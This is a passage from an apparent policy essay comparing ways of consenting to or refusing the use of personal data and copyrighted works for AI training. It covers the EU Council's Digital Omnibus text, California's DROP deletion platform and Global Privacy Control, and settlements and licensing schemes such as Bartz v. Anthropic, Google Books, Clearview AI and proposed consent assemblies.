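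Under the Council's version, as Cornelißen (2026) summarises it in *Daten-Omnibus*, a company may develop and operate an AI system or model on the ground of legitimate interest. Safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object apply to AI processing whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data, such as health information, may remain in the training data only incidentally, and a company may not collect it on purpose.

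| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for AI development | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right, usually with reasons |
| Leftover sensitive data that a developer finds | Delete it, or keep it out of outputs if deletion takes disproportionate effort | Delete it, or keep it out of outputs if deletion is technically impossible |
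| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Refusal set once in the browser | Websites other than media services must respect it | Struck out |

The Council's rule on sensitive data looks stricter than the Commission's, since the expense of deleting the data would not be enough reason for a developer to keep it. But the duty to delete applies to data the company finds, so the more carefully a developer searches, the more it will have to delete. If the data is already in a trained model, the developer will usually say that deletion is impossible and rely on a filter. The regulators' draft guidelines reach a similar result by analogy with the search engine ruling in *GC and Others*, and the Council's text would give developers a firmer basis for it.

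The new article on pseudonymised data could matter as much as the one on AI. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone else holds the key that links them. Suppose a forum replaces each username with a number and sells its archive to a developer. If the developer cannot work out who wrote the posts, the archive would not count as personal data for the developer, who would owe the writers neither notice nor a chance to object. The GDPR would apply again if the developer passed the archive to someone who could identify the writers.

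### Does the balancing test survive?

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the law would assume a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, including those of people who have never used an AI product and wrote their posts decades ago. It also says that the safeguards in the text, the right to object and the general duty to put the GDPR into practice, add nothing because both already apply.

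The Council presents the article as a clarification. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, said the changes would cut compliance costs "while maintaining established policy goals". Cornelißen also thinks the balancing test remains, because the article refers to the legitimate-interest clause, which includes the test. A developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and a regulator could still reject the result.

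On this reading, noyb overstates its case when it says that AI processing would automatically be lawful. It is correct about the right to object in the cases that matter most, since people can already object to training based on legitimate interest. The Council's version would add something only in other cases. For example, a company that claims it needs to train on its customers' chats to perform a contract does not currently have to accept objections.

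Still, the new article would give developers more certainty than they have today. At present, someone who complains about scraping can argue that legitimate interest never covers it. The new article would defeat that argument, and she would have to show that her interests outweighed the developer's in her particular case. That would be difficult, because the developer carries out the assessment and holds the documents.

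The digital rights network EDRi (2026) accepts that companies can rely on legitimate interest if they apply the three-part test correctly, but it opposes a special article for AI. Some governments agreed with parts of this. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR does not single out particular technologies. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data and to anonymise it.

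*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's main objection was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. It was not seeking more privacy, and weeks earlier it had proposed exempting some companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that, so any part of the Council's text may still change. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Aura Salla, a conservative, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection. noyb responds to Salla that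 the change would mostly help the American companies that already hold the most data about Europeans.

### The refusal that a browser would have carried

The Commission also proposed letting users refuse tracking once, in their browsers, instead of on each site's cookie banner. Websites other than media services would have had to respect the browser's signal, and large browser makers would have had four years to build the setting. The proposal resembled Do Not Track, a browser signal that failed because companies could ignore it, but compliance would have been a legal duty.

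The Council removed it. Websites would still ask for consent, though the Council's text lists more purposes that don't need it, such as counting a site's own visitors anonymously. A site would have to let people refuse with one click, then wait four months before asking again for the same purpose, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. Member states would then have two years to write the rules into national law.

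If sites can ask again after four months, someone who refuses tracking on 100 sites she visits regularly may have to refuse up to 300 times a year. With the browser setting, she would have refused once for all of them except any media sites.

France and Germany had opposed the browser signal because they feared for the European economy. The marketing industry had a better argument. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a June position paper, welcomed the deletion because the plan would have given new power to "a handful of gatekeeper browsers". A few companies make nearly all browsers, and one of them, Google, also sells a large share of online advertising. A law could address this by requiring browsers to ask for consent neutrally and pass on the answer unchanged. Deleting the signal protects advertisers from browser makers, but users have to keep clicking through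 consent requests.

### One request to 650 brokers

A data broker sells information about people who have never dealt with it. Californians could already ask each broker to delete their records, but hardly anyone did. Writing to 650 brokers at ten minutes each would take 108 hours, and some brokers made it harder. Reporters found 35 whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's search results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*).

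California's Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, to build a single form for sending deletion requests to all data brokers. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process its requests since 1 August.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains the procedure. A separate state service confirms that the user lives in California. She then enters details that brokers use to recognise people, such as her email address and phone number, and optionally her phone's advertising number or her car's identification number. The platform turns each one into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. A broker hashes its own records in the same way and compares the codes. A match identifies a record to delete. If there is no match, the broker learns nothing readable about her.

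She does not have to ask again, because brokers must return to the list every 45 days and delete any data about her they have acquired since. Within 90 days she can see what each broker did with her request. The matching is exact, so a record under an old email address remains unless she enters that address too.

About 300,000 Californians signed up for the platform in the first five months, 550,000 by early October and more than 600,000 by late November. That is about 1.5 per cent of the state's population, close to the 1.8 per cent who objected when Bisnode emailed them. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Bisnode contacted people directly, while Californians had to hear about the platform for themselves. But although signing up takes only minutes, a small minority have done it so far, and brokers may go on selling everyone else's data.

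### Counting deletions

By early October, according to CalPrivacy, at least one broker had deleted data for 99 per cent of users, and a hundred or more brokers had done so for 70 per cent. In November the agency reported an average of more than 200 deletions per user, or over 120 million in all.

Brokers supply these numbers. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) uses the regulations to explain what a reported deletion means. A broker enters one of four codes for each request: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found. It can truthfully report "deleted" and still keep exempt information, anything the person gave it directly, and copies in backup systems until it next uses those systems. It must also keep enough information to recognise the person next time. Tobin works for a company that makes a privacy app, so he has an interest in people doubting the platform, but his reading follows the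 rules closely.

From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must examine each broker every three years. By then brokers will have reported on themselves for at least 17 months. CalPrivacy began formal rulemaking on the details of the audits in November 2026. Tobin suggests that auditors sample the records marked as deleted and look for them in the broker's files, which would catch errors that no user could see. The news site The Markup has already asked users to help it test whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

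A broker that fails to delete owes $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 people for a month would cost it $6 million. Bisnode's letters would have cost far more than its fine, but in California obeying is much cheaper than paying the penalty, provided that someone notices the failure. CalPrivacy has also pursued brokers that stay off the register, since an unregistered broker never receives the requests. One in Virginia that registered late agreed to pay $36,400 and to honour requests from the platform, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

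### Global Privacy Control

DROP covers data that brokers already hold, while Global Privacy Control, a browser signal, covers data that websites are about to pass on. The signal works much like Do Not Track, but it is a request not to sell or share the user's personal information, and California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other states require businesses to obey it.

In the first well-known case, California's attorney general pursued the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in 2022 after ignoring the signal, among other failings. In 2025 CalPrivacy fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in a case that also involved the signal. That September the three states announced a joint search for businesses that were not honouring it.

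Outsiders can check compliance better here than with any crawler signal that lets a page be fetched but restricts its use. A tester turns the setting on, opens a page and records which advertising trackers load, and a program can repeat this on thousands of sites. The test cannot detect a business that loads no trackers but later sells its customer list.

On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to act on a signal before loading any tracking technology used to sell or share data. Compliance would be easier to test, because a business could no longer explain a tracker by saying it had not yet processed the signal. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. From January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal. EU governments decided against roughly the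 same requirement.

### Who is spared the work

| | Article 88bis, if adopted | DROP | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Each developer, which first assesses itself | Every registered broker | Businesses that sell or share data |
| Can outsiders check | Regulators can, the public hardly at all | Users see brokers' own reports, and audits start in 2028 | Anyone can test for trackers, but not for later sales |
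| How a person is heard | By objecting to each developer, if she knows of it | By one request, and by complaining to the agency | By one setting in each browser |
| What follows a breach | GDPR fines and orders | $200 for each request for each day | Fines by state regulators |

In each case, a person who says nothing is treated as having agreed. California has made refusing easy, while the Council's version would make it easy for developers to proceed without permission. Developers would gain a settled legal ground, but anyone who wanted to keep their data out of AI training would still have to find each company and, under the Council's version, give it their reasons.

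The comparison makes California look better than it should in one respect. European companies need a legal ground before they use anyone's data, and a Polish regulator could order Bisnode to write to millions of people who had asked for nothing. An American broker can usually start selling people's data without one. Californians need an efficient way to refuse partly because their law protects them so little until they do.

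European legislators could still borrow DROP's method. A shared list of people who object to AI training would itself expose them, but DROP avoids most of this problem by storing scrambled codes. A developer could compare a scraped dataset against such a list and remove every page with a matching email address or phone number. This would miss a post that describes someone's illness and gives only her first name. Brokers organize their files by identifier because they sell them that way, but web pages aren't organized like this.

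### Beyond the platform's reach

DROP does not cover data that a person gave a company directly, so it does not affect the data a social network holds about its own users. A change in the law will partly address this from January 2027, when a business that receives a deletion request will have to delete the data it bought from others as well as the data it collected itself (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). The business may keep a list of the people who asked, so that it does not add their data again with its next purchase. People must still send a request to each business separately.

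Publicly available information, which is much of what AI developers scrape, is also exempt. A developer that gathers web pages to train its own model and does not sell them is not normally a data broker, so it receives no requests from the platform.

California amended its general privacy law in 2024 to recognise that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. A resident can therefore ask a developer directly to delete such information, though the exemption for public information may let the developer refuse. DROP will not pass her request to the developer. If a broker sold her record to a developer before she signed up, the broker must delete its own copy, but this does not affect the developer's copy or any model trained on it.

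## Settlements, collective licences and citizens' assemblies, 2011 to 2026

A Californian who uses DROP opts out only for herself, but in a class action, a collective licence or a citizens' assembly, a few people decide for many others, most of whom never asked them to. The question of how far such decisions may reach became serious when Google tried to settle a lawsuit over its scanning of millions of books.

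### Google Books

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large research libraries. It did not ask the copyright owners for permission. It let people search the text and see short excerpts. Authors brought a class action in 2005. The parties settled in 2008 and revised the agreement a year later, after hundreds of objections.

Google would pay owners who made a claim at least $60 for each book it had scanned before May 2009. Most of the agreement concerned future use. Google could keep scanning and sell subscriptions to the whole collection, access to single books and advertising on their pages, if it passed on 63 per cent of the revenue. It needed express permission to show a book still in print, but could show an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. A registry would look for missing owners, and an independent fiduciary would make some decisions,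 including on price, for books that nobody claimed.

In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement. He accepted that a universal digital library would benefit many people and that most of the usual factors favoured the settlement, but concluded that it "would simply go too far". A class can give up claims that arise from the same facts as its lawsuit, but this lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, and the settlement would have let Google sell entire books without the copyright owners' permission. It would also have rewarded Google for copying books without permission, by giving it an advantage over competitors that had not. Chin suggested an opt-in settlement that would cover only owners who joined.

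He also doubted that the authors who sued could represent all the others. According to WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement*, he thought academic authors had different interests, and he was troubled by letters from writers who asked why they had to object when Google should have needed their permission.

Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) points out that almost all of Chin's objections applied only to the part of the deal covering future uses. Paying for past scanning was much less controversial. The limit on future uses was not absolute. Five months later, a federal appeals court considering a settlement over written works in electronic databases would have let the class release claims about future infringements if the class had been adequately represented, as Laboratorium's *A Brief Note on Future Infringement* (2011) explains.

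Google and the authors never agreed on an opt-in version of the settlement. In 2015 an appeals court held that the scanning and the snippets were fair use, so the authors got no compensation for the earlier scanning. They kept the right to be asked before anyone sold their books, but readers did not get the easy access to out-of-print books that the settlement would have given them.

### Buying books, pirating them and training on them

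Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. Most came from Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in August 2024.

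Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, assessed Anthropic's uses of books separately. Training the models was fair use. Alsup considered it highly transformative, and the authors who sued had not alleged that Claude ever gave users copies of their books. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought and destroyed. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and buying the same book later did not undo the infringement.

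Anthropic argued that negotiating licences would cost more than the licences were worth. The evidence was mixed. In 2024 its manager in charge of acquiring books had written to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company reached an agreement with one publisher. Judge Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle them to it. Because he found no legal duty to ask the books' owners for permission, he never had to decide whether asking millions of them was feasible.

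The fair-use ruling bound only the three authors. In July 2025 Alsup certified a class for the piracy claims alone and set a trial for December. US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, with the higher sums reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works eventually listed, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in August to settle for $1.5 billion.

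### Who was in the class

A book qualified for the settlement if Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi and it had a standard book number or an Amazon one. Someone must also have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. The registration rule made the lawsuit manageable, because the official record supplied evidence of ownership for every book at once. It also left out authors whose publishers had not registered their books in time. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Macmillan offered to pay its authors what they had lost through its failure to register.

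Several Italian publishers and many individual authors asked the court to add books to the list. The court refused because owners of unlisted books gave up no rights and can still sue. Few will, since owners who did not register their copyright in time generally can't claim statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, whom the court declined to hear.

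| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies Anthropic downloaded from pirate collections | More than 7 million, including duplicates |
| Works on the list | 482,460 |
| Works for which a notice reached at least one possible owner | 480,114 |
| Works that somebody claimed | 440,490 |
| Works that owners withdrew by the deadline | 1,802 |

The notice campaign shows what individual notice can achieve when somebody pays for it. The settlement administrator collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the Copyright Office and commercial sources, and wrote to 594,945 people by post or email. For 506,194 of them, or 85 per cent, no notice came back as undeliverable. The administrator also sent reminders and advertised on social media and in search results. It expected its whole task to cost about $15 million, or $25 for each person it wrote to. The money comes out of the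 settlement fund, whereas Morton Eisen was required to pay the postage on his two and a quarter million letters himself.

People claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works, compared with around 10 per cent in a typical class action, by the Authors Guild's estimate. The size of the payment must explain much of this, and publishers with long lists of titles had a reason to file for all of them.

Some people still did not learn of the settlement in time. Esquivel, an author who lives in Mexico, told the court that she had received no Spanish translation of the notice. She heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline to opt out. The court let her and her nephew, also her co-author, opt out late. It refused to do the same for an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who had been sent three notices at the right address.

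### What the authors gave up and got

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Owners of listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about what its models produce or about later conduct. Chin had raised few objections to the part of the Google Books deal that similarly released claims over past copying. But the Anthropic release is wider than the piracy claims for which Alsup had certified the class, because it also covers past copying for training.

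The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) responds to authors who objected to the terms. Some wanted more money, and the court answered that they might have lost at trial or waited through years of appeals. Others asked for licences, credit in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, which the court held went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, but it does not have to destroy any models. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. Judge Alsup had earlier found that it trained various models on parts of those collections, but he did not say that these were the released ones.

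Judges also protected the class by limiting its lawyers' fees. The lawyers first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín compared the second request with the hours they had worked, called it a windfall and awarded $101.6 million. The reduction from the first request comes to about $450 per claimed work. She will hold back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed.

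The first payments began in the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that they were reaching authors. Each undisputed work receives $2,203.56 now, about 70 per cent of its share, which implies a total near $3,150. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit, due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November. For most trade books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, so an author may receive about $1,575 in total. Authors who own all their rights receive the full amount. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, tells claimants who disagree about shares to negotiate first and then go to a special master, a neutral court-appointed official whose decision is final.

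### A share in the company that took your picture

Clearview AI scraped billions of pictures of faces from websites and sells the police a search engine that finds other pictures of the person in a given photo. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as the geometry of a face, and people can claim $1,000 or $5,000 for a violation. At those rates Clearview could not have paid even a small fraction of the people in its database.

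The lawyers for a nationwide class agreed to take 23 per cent of Clearview's value, which was about $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. The class gets cash if Clearview goes public or is sold. A court-appointed official can also sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue for a period ending in September 2027. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the arrangement in March 2025.

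The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected that nobody could tell what the class would receive and that the settlement did not require Clearview to change how it operates. The settlement also gives the people in the database a financial stake in the company that put them there, and that stake is worth more if Clearview scrapes more faces and sells more searches.

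If 100 million Americans are in Clearview's face database, the stake comes to about 52 cents each before legal fees. A defender could answer that a bankrupt company would have paid nothing. Clearview had also agreed in 2022, in a separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, to stop selling the database to most private businesses. The class covered anyone in the United States whose face was in the database, and most people had no way to find out whether theirs was, whereas the class in Bartz was a list of books with recorded owners.

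### Licences that cover many owners

Under a licence, unlike a settlement, the owners or somebody acting for them agree before the copying. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses photocopying and scanning for authors and publishers, announced in April 2025 that it would develop a licence for training generative AI, intended for owners too small to negotiate with developers themselves. The licence can cover only works whose owners have authorised the agency, so an owner can refuse by withholding authorisation. GEMA, the German songwriters' society that sued OpenAI, published its own licensing model for music generators in 2024 and asked for 30 per cent of the provider's net income.

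The Nordic countries' extended licences cover works whose owners never joined the licensing organisation. Since 2019 EU copyright law has let any member state allow such licences within its own territory, under conditions that address most of the complaints about Google Books. The organisation must be sufficiently representative, treat non-members like members, and publicise the licence before anyone relies on it, and owners must be able to withdraw easily at any time. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in 2024 to allow these licences for AI training, but withdrew it two months later because artists' groups objected that others would be licensing their work by default.

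In December 2025 an Indian government working paper proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and that owners could not refuse. A single national body would collect a percentage of each developer's worldwide revenue, set by a government-appointed committee, and share it out. Developers would owe nothing until they earned money from a product, which would help new companies, and they would not have to negotiate with anyone. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and argued for an exception with an opt-out.

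The Indian plan would give owners a claim to a share but no right to refuse, whereas the European exception lets them refuse but gives them no right to payment if they don't. An illustrator who would never license her work to an AI company would be offered money instead of the right to refuse that she wants. The Indian plan may be better for a journalist whose reports are already on a hundred websites, since refusing would do little.

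### The freedom to charge nothing

A right to payment can also take a choice away from authors who want no money. The Belgian law that helps publishers bargain with online services also entitles authors and performers to payment from streaming and content-sharing platforms, even after they have assigned their copyright to a producer. They cannot sell or waive this right, and collective organisations collect the money. Google, Spotify, Meta and several record companies challenged the law in *Streamz*.

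On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that European law does not in principle forbid such a scheme. He thought it made sense to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, because an author who signs everything over to a producer may otherwise receive little of the income. But he insisted that the scheme must leave rightholders free to license their works without charge, must not make platforms pay twice for the same use, and must not prevent organisations from granting one licence for several countries.

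The case concerns streaming, but the condition also matters for the design of a European levy on AI developers. Many people publish photographs, software or encyclopedia articles for anyone to reuse. If the judges follow Szpunar and a later court applies the same principle to AI training, a law that charged for every work, with no way to waive payment, would be hard to defend.

### Trusts and cooperatives for data

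Privacy law has few organisations like GEMA, because people do not own information about themselves as songwriters own songs. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Duncan (2023) examined several proposals to fill the gap. In a data trust, an independent steward manages data under a duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries. The members of a data cooperative own it and decide together what others may do with their data, while a data union bargains for its members, often over money. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, lets such intermediaries negotiate terms collectively and help people use their GDPR rights.

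Few data trusts have operated at any size. Duncan's example of a working trust is the one at Johns Hopkins Medicine, which governs how a large network of hospitals and clinics shares information internally and with outside partners. It looks more like a research review board than a union of patients. The best-known plan for a public trust was part of a development on Toronto's waterfront, where Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs wanted to collect data from public spaces. The company abandoned the project.

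Bargaining power is the main difficulty. A cooperative with 100,000 members that refuses to license their posts removes so little of a crawl that the developer will hardly notice. A model can also learn much the same things from people outside the cooperative, the problem Barocas and Nissenbaum described. Music societies had bargaining power because they controlled nearly all the music that broadcasters wanted.

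Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) argue in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* that no opt-out, however good, corrects the imbalance between one creator and a large developer. They want the British government to pilot trusts or cooperatives and set up bargaining for particular sectors.

Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* suggests why developers might agree to bargain. They sell text that competitors can copy to train cheaper models, so they too would gain from enforceable rules about data. In its hypothetical example, a laboratory pays $3 billion for data but keeps $5 billion in contracts that it would have lost to a copycat. The laboratory comes out ahead only if the same rules protect a model's output as well as an author's book. But a developer would prefer to have its own output protected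 and use everyone else's work for free.

### Consent by assembly

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that a group of ordinary people consent or refuse on behalf of everyone affected by a use of data. Their "consent assembly" borrows from citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used for questions such as same-sex marriage and abortion.

The organisers would draw members at random from the affected population and balance the group by characteristics such as gender, income, education and region. The members would learn about the proposed use from the company and from others with different stakes in it. After discussing it, they would decide whether to consent and on what conditions. If a social network wanted to train AI on old public posts, for instance, an assembly might allow posts by adults, exclude support groups for the sick and require a new decision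 before the company used the data for anything else.

Having an assembly decide would spare people hundreds of consent requests that almost nobody reads. It could also cover data that involves several people, such as a group photograph or a conversation, where one person cannot properly consent for the others. A company would also find it hard to wear an assembly down with confusing consent buttons.

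Kyi and colleagues have designed the assembly but not tried it. They used speculative design, imagining a different future in detail, and then worked backwards to the changes needed to reach it. One of their two scenarios replaces ordinary consent notices and the other concerns training generative AI. As evidence that people can agree about privacy, they cite an experiment in which participants reached agreement in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. Those participants were agreeing on settings with a few other people, which is much easier than judging a company's plans on behalf of a country.

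Random selection can also leave out small groups. In an assembly of 100 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no member, unless the organisers reserve a seat. Such groups may have the most to lose from a dataset, as people with rare illnesses do. The assembly will also have little independence if the company itself chooses the experts, pays for the meetings and checks that it is keeping to the conditions.

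An assembly's approval would not count as consent under the GDPR either, because the GDPR requires each person's own agreement. A European developer could instead rely on legitimate interest, using the approval as evidence that people reasonably expected the training. Each person would keep the right to object. This combination seems sensible, since the assembly would examine the plan properly and a person with unusual reasons could still refuse.

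### Speaking for people who never joined

Each of these arrangements binds or affects people who took no part. A class action has the strongest safeguards, and in Bartz the judges' scrutiny clearly changed the result. Bartz also had the easiest class to represent, because everyone on the list wanted more or less the same thing, payment for a pirated book, and 350 people who did not want the deal opted out.

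The people whose work is in training data would rarely form such a uniform class. A novelist may want a high price, a scientist may want wide circulation, and a woman whose diary was included in a web crawl may want it removed. One organisation setting terms for all three would have to choose among their interests, much as Chin feared when academic authors objected to the Google settlement. Separate societies for separate kinds of work reduce the conflict, but someone who posts occasionally on a forum has no obvious society to join.

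### When the cheque costs more than the claim

The administrator of the Bartz settlement expects to spend about $34 per claimed work, which is reasonable for a payment of $3,150. If the same system paid for web pictures worth a few cents each, nearly all the money would go to finding their owners.

Databases of owners exist for books and recordings, so an AI licence for these works could avoid some of this cost by dividing the income according to estimated use, as music societies do. Nobody has such a database for forum posts or holiday photographs. The general levy that Creative Commons proposes is more practical for these than millions of tiny payments, but it cannot replace anyone's permission.

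Small individual payments can still matter if the total is large enough to change what the company does. A developer deciding today whether to download a pirate library knows that the last one cost $1.5 billion. Clearview's class, by contrast, received a stake in the company, which could go on scraping.

### Agreement after the event

Authors in the Bartz class could decide whether to accept money but not whether Anthropic would copy their books, because it had finished downloading them more than three years before they received a notice. The settlement therefore did not replace asking for permission, which Anthropic never did. A collective licence can come earlier, and Kyi and colleagues' assembly would ideally meet before anyone collects the data, though they also want it to decide on new uses of data that companies already hold.

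For books, the settlement deters only piracy. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer may buy a second-hand copy, scan it and train a model on it. The author would receive no money from the sale, no notice and no chance to refuse.
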